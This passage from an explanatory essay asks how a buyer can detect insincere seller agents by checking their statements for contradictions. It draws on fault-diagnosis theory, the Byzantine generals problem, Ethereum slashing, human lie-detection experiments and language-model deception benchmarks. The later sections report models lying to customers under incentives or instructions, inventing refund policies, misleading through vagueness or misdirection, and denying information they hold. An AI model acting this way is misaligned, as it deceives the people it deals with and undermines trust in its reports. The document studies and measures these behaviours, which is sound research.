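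A buyer can find some shared errors by asking each model about a claim and its opposite. A model that accepts both "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" must be wrong about one of them, which the buyer can see without knowing any arithmetic. But if two models both accept the first claim and reject the second, this check misses their shared error because neither model contradicts itself. In experiments by Gorbett and colleagues, contradictions of this kind revealed between 30% and 78% of the errors that models shared in their text answers.

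None of this weakens the colouring test, because its proof already allows the agents to share any plan. Copies have an advantage only when the claim can be false without forcing the agents into a contradiction.

### Agents that vouch for each other

The buyer can ask other sellers about a seller instead of questioning that seller's own agents. Preparata, Metze and Chien (1966), in *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems*, studied a similar problem in computers whose parts test one another. A sound part always reports correctly whether the part it tests is sound, while a faulty part may report anything. An engineer has to work out from the reports alone which parts are faulty.

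If the agents are sellers, a reliable seller's verdict on another seller is always right, and an unreliable seller's verdict may be right or wrong. If A accuses B of being unreliable, at least one of them is, because a reliable A would be right about B. If A vouches for C and B accuses C, at least one of A and B is unreliable. The buyer does not learn which one in either case.

Preparata and colleagues proved that if up to $t$ of $n$ parts may be faulty, the engineer can be sure of identifying them only if

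$$n \geq 2t + 1$$

so the sound parts must be a majority. Four sellers are enough to show why. A and B vouch for each other and accuse C and D, while C and D vouch for each other and accuse A and B. Perhaps A and B are reliable and the other two are lying. But C and D may equally well be the reliable pair, and all twelve verdicts would be exactly the same. Each seller has already judged every other, so the buyer has no further verdicts to ask for. The same is true of any two camps of equal size, and if even more sellers may be unreliable, the buyer can't safely side with the larger camp either.

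If every agent judges every other, a reliable majority is enough to identify the unreliable agents. Suppose at most two of five sellers are unreliable. The buyer looks for a circle of three sellers in which each vouches for the next. If one seller in the circle is reliable, its verdict is correct, so the next one is reliable too, and so on round the circle. The three are therefore all reliable or all unreliable, and since at most two sellers are unreliable, all three must be reliable. The buyer can then accept their verdicts on the other two. Such a circle always exists, because at least three sellers are reliable and they all vouch for one another.

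The buyer doesn't need all twenty verdicts. Preparata and colleagues describe arrangements that use only ten, with two judges for each of the five sellers. Each seller needs at least two judges because a single judge might be unreliable.

An honest seller cannot test whether a rival is sincere, because it can see no more of the rival's beliefs than the buyer can. It is reasonable to assume that a working circuit can test another circuit, and sellers might be able to judge each other's stock by inspecting each other's warehouses. In that case, an honest inspector that miscounts would be "unreliable" in the same sense as a liar.

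The buyer also has to know that most agents are reliable, and in an open system it usually doesn't. One owner can enter a hundred agents that all vouch for each other. Even a hundred agents with different, honest owners may all make the same mistake if they run on the same model.

### Telling different listeners different things

In the system that Preparata and colleagues studied, the engineer reads every report, but listeners in a market often don't hear what a speaker tells others. A seller with ten units can promise all ten to each of two buyers. Neither buyer will notice the contradiction unless they compare what they heard, and then each has to decide whether to believe the other.

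Lamport, Shostak and Pease examined this difficulty in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982) through a story about generals camped around an enemy city. The generals communicate only by messenger, and some may be traitors. A commander sends an order to the lieutenants, who then tell each other what they received. All loyal lieutenants must do the same thing, and if the commander is loyal, they must obey the order.

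With one traitor among three generals, no procedure can guarantee both that loyal lieutenants obey a loyal commander and that they act alike. Suppose the first lieutenant receives the order "attack", and the second lieutenant reports having received "retreat". Either the commander sent two different orders or the second lieutenant is lying, and the first lieutenant sees the same messages in both cases. Since the commander may be loyal, the first lieutenant has to attack. But if the commander did send two different orders, the second lieutenant has to retreat for the same reason, so the two loyal lieutenants do different things.

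A fourth general solves the problem if there is still only one traitor. Each of the three lieutenants tells the others what the commander ordered, then follows the majority of the three versions received. If the commander is the traitor and sends "attack" to two lieutenants and "retreat" to the third, all three have two reports of "attack" and one of "retreat", so they all attack. If a lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant has the commander's real order and an accurate report from the other loyal lieutenant, so the majority is correct even if the traitor lies. Lamport and colleagues proved that, with spoken messages, the generals can succeed only if more than two thirds of them are loyal.

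This requirement is stricter than the simple majority that Preparata and colleagues needed. Three parts are enough to identify one faulty part when a single engineer sees all the reports, but three generals can't reliably agree if one is a traitor, because the traitor can tell each of the others something different.

Lamport and colleagues showed that signed messages remove the two-thirds limit, so the loyal generals can reach agreement however many traitors there are. If every general signs their orders and nobody can forge or alter a signed message, a lieutenant can no longer lie about what the commander wrote. A commander who signs "attack" for one lieutenant and "retreat" for the other gives them proof of treachery as soon as they exchange the two orders. Both can then take an action they agreed on in advance for this case, such as retreating.

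The two buyers could use signatures in the same way. If the seller signs both promises, either buyer can show the pair to the other, or to a court, and nobody has to take a buyer's word for it. But the buyers have to meet or publish what they received. Signatures also don't help if the seller signs the same false stock report for everyone. Similarly, the generals' problem requires loyal generals to act alike, but they can all agree to carry out a disastrous order.

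### Signed contradictions as proof of a broken rule

Proof-of-stake blockchains punish this kind of contradiction automatically. A blockchain is a shared ledger that many computers extend, one block of entries at a time. On Ethereum, one of the largest, "validators" put down a deposit and sign votes on which blocks belong in the ledger. Voting power depends on the size of the deposit, so an owner gains no extra influence by splitting one deposit among a hundred agents.

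According to Consensys' *Understanding slashing in Ethereum staking*, a validator loses part of its deposit, a penalty known as slashing, if it signs two different blocks for the same time slot, votes for two candidates for the same block, or casts a vote that "surrounds" another of its votes. Each vote links an earlier checkpoint in the ledger to a later one, and a vote linking checkpoint 3 to checkpoint 6 surrounds one linking 4 to 5.

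Slashing, unlike inferring insincerity from a contradiction, requires no assumptions about beliefs. Two conflicting votes whose signatures match the same validator's key prove that somebody used that key to sign both, which is against the rules whatever the signer believed. But a validator that votes only once, for a block it believes to be wrong, leaves no contradiction.

The proof also doesn't show that anyone meant to cheat. Lido's *Slashing prevention*, a guide for people who run validators, warns that an operator can easily cause a double signature by running the same key on two setups. Operators may keep a second machine ready because a validator earns less when it goes offline. If both machines are running and have received different messages from the network, each may vote for the block that its own data supports. Both votes are then as sincere as a program's vote can be, but they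 conflict and are signed with the same key.

In September 2025, Ethereum slashed 39 validators in one such incident. The validators belonged to Ankr, a commercial validator operator, and signed their votes with SSV Network's software. SSV Network's *Slashing post mortem September 2025* (2025) reports that Ankr traced the problem to a maintenance mistake that had left the same keys active on a second system. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum slashing wipes funds of 40 validators punished for double-signing* puts one validator's loss at about $1,300, which would make the total more than $52,000 if the others lost as much. It also cites Ethereum developer Preston Vanloon, who explained that such errors usually come from running keys in several places.

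The share of all slashings that were accidents is harder to establish. MigaLabs' *Slashed Validators Discrepancies in popular Block Explorers* (2024) counted 438 slashed validators up to 17 September 2024, and two other trackers listed 439, but these totals don't separate mistakes from attacks. A year later, a single mistake by Ankr added almost 9% to that count. If Vanloon is right about the usual cause, most validators slashed on Ethereum for contradictory statements had careless rather than dishonest operators.

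## Experiments with people: do liars contradict themselves more?

Psychologists can test whether liars contradict themselves more often than honest people do, because they decide who lies in an experiment. We can't make the same comparison between dishonest and honest operators from Ethereum's record of slashed validators, because nobody knows how many of those validators had dishonest operators.

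In a typical experiment, some participants do something innocent, such as having lunch together. Others commit a mock offence, such as taking a wallet from an empty room, and must then claim that they were at lunch. An interviewer questions everyone, often more than once, and coders count the repetitions, omissions, additions and contradictions in each person's answers. If someone mentions a red car on Monday, leaving it out on Friday is an omission, and saying it was blue is a contradiction. Researchers often combine these counts into one score, or simply rate how consistent the statements seem, so people can get a low consistency score without contradicting themselves.

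### Four kinds of consistency

*What does consistency reveal about credibility?* summarises this research in four meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies statistically. They cover 52 studies with about 4,370 participants and 257 separate measurements of the difference between liars and truthful people. Each meta-analysis deals with a different comparison, and each reports the difference as an effect size, *g*:

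$$g \approx \frac{\text{average consistency of truthful participants} - \text{average consistency of liars}}{\text{standard deviation within the groups}}$$

The exact formula includes a slight correction for small samples. A *g* of 0 means that liars are as consistent as truthful people on average, and a *g* of 1 means that the truthful average is one standard deviation higher. The last column shows how often a randomly chosen truthful person would be more consistent than a randomly chosen liar, calculated from *g* assuming that the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width.

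| Kind of consistency | What coders compare | *g* | Truthful person more consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-statement | Details within one interview | 0.22 | 56% |
| Between-statement | One person's separate interviews | 0.05 | 51% |
| Within-group | Statements by people who claim to have been together | 0.39 | 61% |
| Statement-evidence | A statement and independently known facts | 1.38 | 84% |

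The data from separate interviews were nearly ten times as probable if liars and truthful people are equally consistent as if they aren't. This is good evidence that there is no difference, not just a failure to find one. For groups, the same calculation favoured "no difference" by only 1.4 to 1, which is too weak to support a conclusion, and individual experiments found opposite effects. The evidence for a difference within one interview was also weak, at 1.9 to 1, and depended mainly on a few contradictions.

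Singh's contradictions "at about the same time" would usually fall within one interview. The evidence from single interviews tends to support Singh, since outright contradictions produced most of the difference between liars and truth-tellers, but they were too rare to expose many liars. They are also rare between interviews. The psychologists Pär Anders Granhag and Leif Strömwall had participants describe a staged violent incident three times over 11 days, and coders found no direct contradictions in the statements they checked, true or false.

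### Repeating and reconstructing

Truthful people can contradict themselves because they report what they remember, and memories change even though the facts fit together. Granhag and Strömwall therefore proposed that liars repeat while truthful people reconstruct. A liar who expects questions prepares a story and sticks to it, whereas a truthful person tries to recall the event afresh each time, losing some details and recovering others. The liar's preparation could then make the false story about as consistent as the truthful one, which would explain why separate interviews show no difference.

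*The effect of credibility assessment techniques on consistency and subsequent memory* (Dianiska and Meissner, 2023) cites an experiment by Gilbert and Fisher in which people recalled the same event twice. Details they gave both times were accurate 95% of the time, compared with 93% for details they left out the second time and 87% for details they added. Contradictory details were accurate only 49% of the time, as expected, since at most one of two contradictory versions can be right. An omission or addition is therefore weak evidence that a witness is mistaken, let alone lying.

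How suspects prepare mostly fits the account. According to *Detecting Deception within Small Groups* (Vernham, Granhag and Mac Giolla, 2016), lying groups tend to agree on a simple, vague story in advance, while truthful groups tend to rely on memory and trust that the truth will be apparent. An Al Qaeda manual that police in Manchester found in 2000 recommends practising answers to likely questions and keeping to the cover story even when shown evidence against it. But in *Come lie with me*, Sakrisvold (2022) observed pairs preparing for interviews and found that truthful pairs were also concerned with establishing a story.

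In Dianiska and Meissner's own experiment, true accounts were more consistent than false ones when students repeated them a week later. The students had completed a scavenger hunt in two parts of a university campus. They described one of those parts truthfully and invented a visit to a third. They had five or six minutes to prepare the lie, with only basic information about the buildings. Liars may be less able to stay consistent by repeating their story when they have had little time to prepare it and a week to forget it.

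### Liars who prepare together

Pairs of liars have a further reason to prepare, because each person's story has to match the other's. *Partners in crime* (Granhag, Strömwall and Jonsson, 2003) compared ten pairs who had eaten lunch together with ten who only claimed to have. An interviewer questioned each person twice. The lying pairs agreed with each other more than the truthful pairs did. In all, coders found only three cases of people contradicting their own earlier statements.

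*Partners under pressure* (Sakrisvold, Granhag and Mac Giolla, 2017) also found considerably more agreement in lying pairs, this time where one member had committed the offence and the other supplied the alibi. Truthful people can disagree because they notice or remember different things. In *Consistency amongst pairs*, a study of children who had attended the same science event, between 32% and 55% of all the details recalled came from only one of the two witnesses. The other witness probably omitted most of these details rather than contradicting them, but a coder who scores overlap will still count them against the pair.

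In work that Vernham and colleagues review, Vrij and colleagues found that lying pairs agreed with each other as much as truthful pairs did on questions they could have foreseen, but less on unexpected ones, such as where things were in the restaurant. They correctly classified 60% to 80% of participants from the answers to the unexpected questions.

An unexpected question is useful only if honest people can answer it. When Sakrisvold and colleagues compared what pairs remembered about less noticeable details, agreement fell among both lying and truthful pairs, but much further among the truthful ones. A question about the pattern on the tablecloth might catch liars unprepared, but two honest diners might never have looked at it.

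### An interview designed to defeat repetition

Masip, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues (2016), in *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception*, suspected that earlier experiments had made it too easy for liars to repeat their stories consistently. Participants had known that more interviews were coming, and the questions covered the main events, which any liar would prepare. Masip and colleagues tried to remove both advantages.

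Researchers gave 24 criminology students a key and told them to steal a wallet from a seminar room. Another 24 spent the time in an office, where they played Tetris, did sums, looked up "dinosaur" on Wikipedia and watched part of a documentary. The thieves had to claim they had done this too, but could first ask the experimenter anything about the office tasks. Of their 215 questions, 197 were about the main events and only five were about incidental details.

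The interviewer asked eight questions about the main events and eight about incidental details, such as how many chairs were in the office. To make inventing answers harder, the interviewer timed the replies and warned that slow ones would look suspicious. A week later the students came back expecting a separate experiment, but had to answer the same questions again.

This time the liars were less consistent. They gave the same answer in both interviews to 71% of the questions, compared with 89% for the truthful students. A changed answer was therefore about 2.6 times as common among liars. But a statistical model that used only this information classified only 33 of the 48 students correctly.

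Evasive answers such as "I don't remember" were more revealing. Liars gave them to 28% of the questions and truthful students to 6%. They also made the liars look more consistent than they were, because repeating "I don't remember" counts as giving the same answer twice. When Masip and colleagues counted repeated evasions as a sign of lying, the model classified 45 of the 48 correctly. Comparing the answers with what had been in the office worked best. Liars got at most 53% of the answers right, while truthful students got at least 65%.

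The incidental questions didn't work quite as planned, because liars changed their answers to these *less* often than their answers about the main events. Perhaps inventing an answer under pressure made it memorable. The surprise second interview and the week's delay may therefore have mattered more. In earlier experiments by Mac Giolla and Granhag, liars were as consistent as truthful people even on unexpected questions, but the three interviews followed one another almost immediately. The questions were unexpected only the first time, and the liars had no time to forget their answers.

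Masip's procedure also made liars easier to catch than they might be in a real investigation. The liars knew only what they had thought to ask about the office, and the experimenters knew every correct answer. A thief who had spent an hour in that office the day before would have been harder to catch.

### How people use inconsistency

In a follow-up, Masip, Martínez and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Detect Deception from Evasive Answers and Inconsistencies across Repeated Interviews*, gave transcripts of these interviews to 475 psychology students and 142 Spanish police officers. Each page showed a suspect's answers from both interviews side by side. Some readers judged the suspects however they liked. Others had to count one kind of clue and apply a cut-off from the first experiment. The table shows how many suspects they classified correctly, alongside the results of the statistical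 model:

| Basis for the judgment | Model | Students | Police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency between interviews | 69% | 65% | 60% |
| Evasive answers | 88% | 87% | 85% |
| Consistency and evasive answers | 94% | 88% | 93% |
| Comparison with the correct answers | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Reader's own judgment | – | 76% | 77% |

Readers who considered only consistency did worse than those who received no instructions. They mistook many truthful suspects for liars, apparently because they rated the answers about incidental details as less consistent than the coders in the first experiment had. Masip and colleagues couldn't explain this difference in ratings. Of the students without instructions, 90% also mentioned consistency or inconsistency between the interviews as a reason for their judgments, but they probably did better because they noticed other things too, such as suspects not knowing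 the answers. The original interviewers, who had each seen only one of a suspect's two interviews, were right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing.

People rely on consistency even outside interviews designed to make it useful. In *How Dutch legal professionals assess statement credibility* (2026), 66% of 79 professionals named consistency as one of their criteria. But judging pairs of suspects by their consistency is only modestly successful. Vernham and colleagues report accuracy between 52.5% and 70% for adult pairs.

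This reliance is at least somewhat selective. When Sakrisvold gave readers short written cases, they found contradictory statements less believable than consistent ones and were more inclined to think the suspect guilty. Statements that merely had little in common did not have the same effect. This distinction is sensible because honest witnesses often leave things out, but people still need a way to tell honest contradictions from dishonest ones. CREST's *When does inconsistency matter?* warns practitioners that some inconsistencies result naturally from how people remember.

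### Holding back the evidence

Comparing statements with evidence separates liars from truthful people better than the other three comparisons do, and it works better when interviewers don't reveal their evidence too soon. Suppose the police have a suspect's fingerprints on a briefcase from which somebody stole a wallet. If they mention the fingerprints at the start, a thief can say, "I moved the briefcase while I was looking for something." If they first ask whether the suspect touched the briefcase, a thief may well deny it, while an innocent person who moved it has little reason to. Interviewers can also disclose evidence gradually, from vague hints to specific facts, so that a liar may have to change the story at each step.

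*A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (2021) found that guilty suspects contradicted the evidence more than innocent ones did. Late and gradual disclosure both drew more contradictions from guilty suspects than early disclosure did. The review also found signs that small studies may have inflated some of the effects, so the averages may overstate the advantage of late and gradual disclosure.

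In these experiments, a statement that conflicts with the evidence is usually a lie, because people seldom make honest mistakes about whether they have just stolen a wallet, and the experimenters know that their evidence is sound. Sellers make honest mistakes about their stock much more often, so a buyer shouldn't expect evidence to separate liars from honest sellers as reliably as it does in the laboratory.

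### What may hold for software agents

An agent doesn't need a human mind to prepare one story and stick to it, as the two-record agent shows. The human experiments therefore support the worry that an insincere agent will pass comparisons of its statements if it expects them.

Independent evidence should remain useful, because a false stock report conflicts with accurate warehouse records no matter who sends it. It may also help to withhold the evidence at first. A buyer with a carrier's log could ask the seller's agent when its last delivery arrived, and mention the log only after hearing the answer. This fails if the agent can also read the log. An owner who learns which records buyers check can also change the false story to match them in all of its agents at once, so this method may not work for long.

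Forgetting makes truthful people look inconsistent, but it is less likely to affect honest programs. An honest program can read the same database entry today and next week and give the same answer. A contradiction might therefore be stronger evidence against a program than against a person. But a lying program doesn't have to forget its answers either, and honest programs have other innocent reasons to contradict themselves. The experiments found no difference in consistency between liars and truthful people across separate interviews, but that doesn't show which of these effects is larger in programs.

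Masip's use of time pressure also depends on human limits. A program that logs the answers it invents may never need to say "I don't remember", while one that saves nothing may do worse than the students. Changed answers were 2.6 times as common among liars in a group of 48 criminology students, but a buyer can't assume the same ratio for insincere agents. To find the rate for a particular kind of agent, researchers have to test agents of that kind, knowing which ones are lying.

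## Experiments with language-model agents: comparing what they say

Researchers can tell a language model to lie, as they told some of their human participants to, but then they learn only whether it follows instructions. To find out whether it lies without being told to, they need to establish what it believes. A common method is to ask about the same fact twice, once when the model has a reason to lie and once when it doesn't. The researchers treat the answer given without such a reason as the model's belief, and count the other answer as a lie if it conflicts.

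### Asking with and without a reason to lie

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 1,500 test cases, each about a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020 (11.4%). A "pressure prompt" puts the model in a situation where a false statement would be useful, for example when writing a press statement. The researchers also ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions for yes-or-no facts. Another language model extracts what each answer asserts, and a program compares the assertions.

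This procedure meets most of the conditions for inferring insincerity from a contradiction. The same model gives all the answers about the same fact. If its neutral answers conflict, Ren and colleagues conclude that it has no settled belief and don't count a lie. They also avoided pressure prompts that mention new evidence, because these might change what the model believes. An ordinary contradiction doesn't show which statement was insincere, but here the researchers can point to the one that the model had a reason to falsify. They could still miss a model that lies consistently, because its neutral answers would contain the same lie.

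Refusing or hedging doesn't count as lying either. Even so, the ten models of early 2025 that Ren and colleagues list, now long out of date, lied in 27% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 63% (Grok 2) of cases. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more often right about the facts but also tended to lie more. A seller's agent that answers every factual question correctly may therefore be no more sincere than one that makes mistakes.

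As a check, after GPT-4o had answered, the researchers tried to remove the pressure and asked it whether it had told the truth. Its replies agreed with their classification 83.6% of the time. This supports the classification somewhat, but it is another comparison between statements by the same model.

### An agent that knows what it owes the customer

MASK tests isolated answers rather than conversations like those between a buyer and a seller. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests 18 models as a company's customer-service agent. Its benchmark, KnownLieBench, has 112 cases in eight areas, including retail refunds, security deposits and health insurance. Each case comes with a customer record and a written policy taken from a real law or a retailer's published rules. The customer is entitled to what they ask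 for in 64 cases, and a refusal is correct in the other 48.

Before each conversation, the researchers give the model the policy and the record and ask what the customer is entitled to. They tell it that no customer is present and nothing is at stake. They score a conversation for lying only if the customer is entitled to what they request and the model answered correctly beforehand. Each conversation runs under one of three sets of private instructions. The control instructions tell the model to follow the policy. The incentive instructions tell it, for example, that the company wants to cut cash refunds and that each one will count against the model's record. The third set tells it to deny the refund and invent a plausible reason.

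The table shows how often some of the models lied. The ranges cover three versions of the customer, which differed in how much they trusted the agent at the start.

| Model | Lied with an incentive alone | Lied when told to |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0–2% | 0–2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0% | 13–24% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% | 36–38% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3–5% | 83–84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9–16% | 86–88% |
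| Qwen3.7-Max | 30–44% | 89–94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47–50% | 94–98% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52–54% | 86–87% |

Thirteen of the 18 models lied in more than 80% of conversations when told to, whichever customer they met. Some of the thirteen, such as MiniMax-M2.7, hardly ever lied when they had only an incentive to. So a buyer that knows which model a seller uses may still have little idea how honest the seller's agent is, because that depends on instructions the buyer can't see.

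Ignorance and random slips explain few of these lies. In the control conversations, no model for which Liu and colleagues give a figure made false claims more than 2.1% of the time. "Incentive alone" slightly overstates the incentive's role, though, because the model could take the private note's instruction to avoid refunds "by any means available" as permission to lie. The neutral question covers only what the customer is owed, so an agent that invents a fee is counted as lying even though nobody has checked whether it knew there was no such fee. When the researchers counted only lies from conversations where the agent never revealed what the customer was owed, the average rate under the incentive fell from 21.9% to 14.7% for the 15 models they could reanalyse.

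The customer was also a language model, GPT-4o-mini. For the 11 models that lied most under the incentive, Liu and colleagues report that it caught 72% of lies when its trust started low and 32% when it started high. When the agents were instructed to lie, it caught 95% and 57% respectively. Its trust made almost no difference to how often the agents lied.

This customer could look up the policy and its own account before replying. The researchers' instructions encouraged wary customers to do so often and trusting customers to do so only if something sounded clearly off, so much of the effect of trust was built into the instructions. Outside debt collection, between 82% and 96% of lies involved an invented policy, which a look-up would expose. The customer was therefore checking statements against evidence, and its success doesn't show that it could have caught the agents by comparing their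 statements with one another. The detection rates also cover only conversations in which the agent lied. To calculate a likelihood ratio, we would also need to know how often the customer accused honest agents.

### Who can ask the neutral question

Both benchmarks depend on the experimenter being able to remove a model's reason to lie and then question the same model again. A buyer in an open system usually can't do this. Even if the buyer phrases a question about stock neutrally, the seller's agent reads it along with the seller's private instructions and answers as an agent trying to make a sale.

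If the buyer knows which model the seller uses, it could question another copy of that model. The copy might explain refund law correctly, which would suggest that the seller's agent knows the law too. But the copy has no access to the seller's stock records, so its answers can't show whether the seller's agent believes there are ten units. The seller may also have trained its version further. A market's operator could do better by requiring sellers to submit their agents and records for neutral questioning. The operator would then need assurance that the agent it questioned is the one that deals with customers, and a published proof of sincerity has the same problem.

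Experimenters can also ask agents for their private plans, as Shi and colleagues did in their games. Where GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick broke their word most often, more than 90% of the broken announcements already conflicted with the agent's plan, so by the agent's own account they were insincere from the start. In the game where someone has to volunteer, only 4.5% of GPT-5.2's broken announcements were planned, which suggests that it usually meant what it announced and then changed its mind. The other players saw a broken announcement in both cases. Even the experimenters had only the agent's written account of its intentions, and they caution that this text may not reflect the process that produced its choice.

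### Interrogating an invented person

A buyer that can't remove the agent's instructions can still ask it many questions. *PICON* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on persona agents, language models that play a particular person with an age, a job and a family. Researchers use them in place of human participants. The method borrows from a declassified CIA report on how the Hungarian secret police exposed false identities.

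An automated interviewer asks ten basic questions about the persona's life, then 40 more that it chooses based on earlier answers. At the end it repeats the first ten. Kim and colleagues score three kinds of consistency: internal (whether the answers contradict one another), external (whether they conflict with facts found on the web) and retest (whether the repeated questions get the same answers). They interviewed ten personas from each of eight systems, and 63 people who answered about their own lives.

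Their headline result is that no system matched the people overall. The separate components tell a more complicated story:

| Speakers | Answers that didn't contradict earlier ones | Questions given a real answer | Web-checked claims not refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94% | 86% | 95% |
| Character.ai | 75% | 81% | 79% |
| Human Simulacra | 88% | 74% | 89% |
| Nemotron | 97% | 71% | 97% |
| DeepPersona | 98% | 62% | 98% |
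| Li et al. | 97% | 60% | 98% |
| Twin 2K 500 | 98% | 38% | 100% |
| Consistent LLM | 96% | 20% | 100% |
| OpenCharacter | 54% | 11% | 70% |

Personas from five of the eight systems contradicted themselves less often than people did. A buyer that trusted whoever was most consistent would have believed these invented people over the real ones. The systems scored badly overall mainly because Kim and colleagues also penalise evasive or irrelevant replies, which all eight gave more often than people did. Among Masip's students who had stolen a wallet, evasive answers were also more revealing than inconsistency. But the persona agents had nothing to gain by evading questions, and the two systems at the bottom of the table often gave irrelevant replies, which looks more like poor training than concealment.

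The long interviews did expose contradictions that an interviewer would miss by comparing answers only in pairs. One persona named its spouse, later said that the person of that name had died in 2004, and then gave 2018 as the date on the marriage certificate. Any two of these statements could be true together, but not all three, as with Lewis's beliefs about the street and the railway.

Checking claims on the web had a more basic limit. Even the people said something searchable in only about half of their answers, because most of the questions were about their private lives. A buyer would have the same trouble checking a seller's stock, which is rarely public.

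### Misleading without saying anything false

Evasion is a bigger obstacle when an agent does have something to hide. For *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games of a text version of *Among Us*. Most players are crewmates with tasks to finish, but one or more are impostors who secretly kill the others. When a player reports a body, everyone discusses who did it and votes on whether to expel someone. The language model Llama 3.2 played every part, and another model, Gemini, classified what the players said.

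Of the statements that Gemini classified as deceptive, 91.2% were vague or noncommittal, 2.2% were false and 0.7% left out something relevant. Gemini couldn't classify the rest. The paper illustrates a false statement with "I was in Medbay the whole time". One witness who saw the speaker elsewhere is enough to contradict this. An example of a vague statement is "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened". It is hard to think of a report from another player that would conflict with it.

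A vague statement is true in more situations than a precise one, so fewer statements can contradict it. Suppose a seller could have anything from 0 to 99 units. "We have ten" is false for 99 of the 100 possible counts, while "we have some" is false only when the count is 0. A seller that says only "we have some" can hardly contradict itself, and an inspector will rarely prove it wrong. But the buyer learns very little from this, and so has good reason to insist on a number.

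Vague wording alone isn't a sign of guilt, since it was also the most common label for the crewmates' statements that Gemini marked as deceptive. Games in which the players expelled more people contained more vague wording. Milkowski and Weninger interpret this as impostors responding to suspicion, but those games may simply have contained more discussion. Vague wording had no reliable link with winning.

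The customer-service agents in KnownLieBench, by contrast, readily invented policies. This may be because Llama 3.2 is an older model, but the situations also differ. A player in *Among Us* can just suggest where to look next, while an agent that refuses a refund has to give the customer some reason.

Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026), in *Trilemma*, created this sort of pressure in a simulated office. Personal agents divided up work for four employees, two of whom had told colleagues in confidence that they wanted to avoid a third because he had harassed them. Another agent kept asking for reasons. Among agents running on models that anyone can download, 135 tried to keep their employee away from him, and 107 of these misled the others about why. Some made false claims, for example that their employee was better suited to the other task. A private message showed that she was unprepared for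 it, but the colleagues who heard the claim hadn't seen that message.

Other agents cited a true consideration as if it were their actual reason. Taraz and colleagues call this misdirection, and it is even harder to expose. Everything the agent says about the work is true, so its statements agree with one another and with the records. The only insincere part is the suggestion that this is why it wants the task. Like "I intend to ship on Friday", that is a claim about the agent's state of mind.

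More recent models also mislead without stating falsehoods. In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) had four agents choose among four rooms. Three rooms contained food, which was worth more to an agent that didn't have to share it. Agents lost points in the fourth, the "death room". One agent was told which room this was, and the others didn't know that anyone had been told. Eight models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, took turns as the informed agent.

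The informed agent deceived the others in 73% of 392 games, by a broad definition that includes keeping quiet. The rate ranged from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. In nearly all the games counted as deceptive, the agent either proposed the death room to someone else or let a plan go ahead that would send someone there. Only one game was classified under false statements about a room's safety or about what the agent knew.

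Casey and colleagues then told all the players that one of them had the information, without revealing who. Deception dropped sharply in six of the eight models, but the number of games in the false-statement category rose from one to 42. In 39 of them, the informed agent denied having the information when asked directly, which meant it had to either tell the truth or lie. Later evidence could at least contradict such a denial, although the other players had none.

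### Other reasons for a model to contradict itself

A buyer that catches a contradiction has to consider how often honest agents produce one. Randomness is one cause, and Liu and colleagues measured its effect by running three models again on the same cases. When a model was given only an incentive, its rate of lying within one area, such as refunds, changed by 9 percentage points on average. Each area has only eight cases that count, so a single different outcome can shift the rate by 12.5 points. Still, the change means an agent with the same instructions may lie to one customer and tell the next the truth.

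Persona agents can answer inconsistently even when the model's word choice isn't random. Kim and colleagues asked their agents the same ten basic questions again in a new session, where the agents couldn't see their earlier answers. Between 31% and 92% of the answers matched, depending on the system. The researchers then made the models always choose the most probable next word, but changed the order of the questions. This time between 15% and 95% matched, so some personas' answers to basic questions about themselves depended on the order in which they were asked.

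Arguing with a model is an even surer way to make it contradict itself. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice exam questions to seven models set to answer without randomness. Whenever a model answered correctly, they showed it an argument for a wrong option and asked again. The most stable model, Qwen3.5-35B, abandoned 17.5% of its correct answers, and Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 97.3%.

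Earlier experiments often challenged models with questions such as "Are you sure?", which made it hard to tell whether the model was persuaded or merely agreeable. Nikeghbal and colleagues left out such signs of disagreement, so many of the models' switches may be sincere, if mistaken, changes of mind. But models switched 7 points more often on average when told that they had written the same argument themselves in an earlier session, an increase that the argument's content can't explain.

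These rates limit what a buyer can learn by arguing. GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4% of its correct answers. Suppose an honest seller's agent gave up correct stock reports at that rate when a buyer disputed them. Even if *every* insincere agent also changed its report, the likelihood ratio would be only

$$\frac{1}{0.234} \approx 4.3$$

For an agent as easily swayed as Llama 3.1 8B, it would be at most 1.03, so the buyer would learn almost nothing from a changed answer. An agent that reads its stock from a database should be harder to persuade to change the figure than a model answering exam questions from memory. The buyer can also repeat its question without suggesting that the first answer was wrong.

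When a model plays a role, it is unclear what should count as a lie. A model that writes a misleading press statement could be lying, or it could be speaking as a character whose job is to defend the company. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model believes as its default assistant character, even if the statement fits the persona it is playing. Sturgeon and colleagues provide some support for this definition, since they found that a historical role changed what a model said much more than it changed the model's internal representation of the truth. In MASK, Ren and colleagues left out obvious role-play and fiction, but they acknowledge that GPT-4o may have stayed in character when they asked whether it had lied.

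The buyer can excuse a false statement as acting only if the buyer could have known that the speaker was acting. KnownLieBench's instructions for lying about refunds also give the model a role, "retention specialist", but the customer who loses the refund doesn't know that the agent is playing it.

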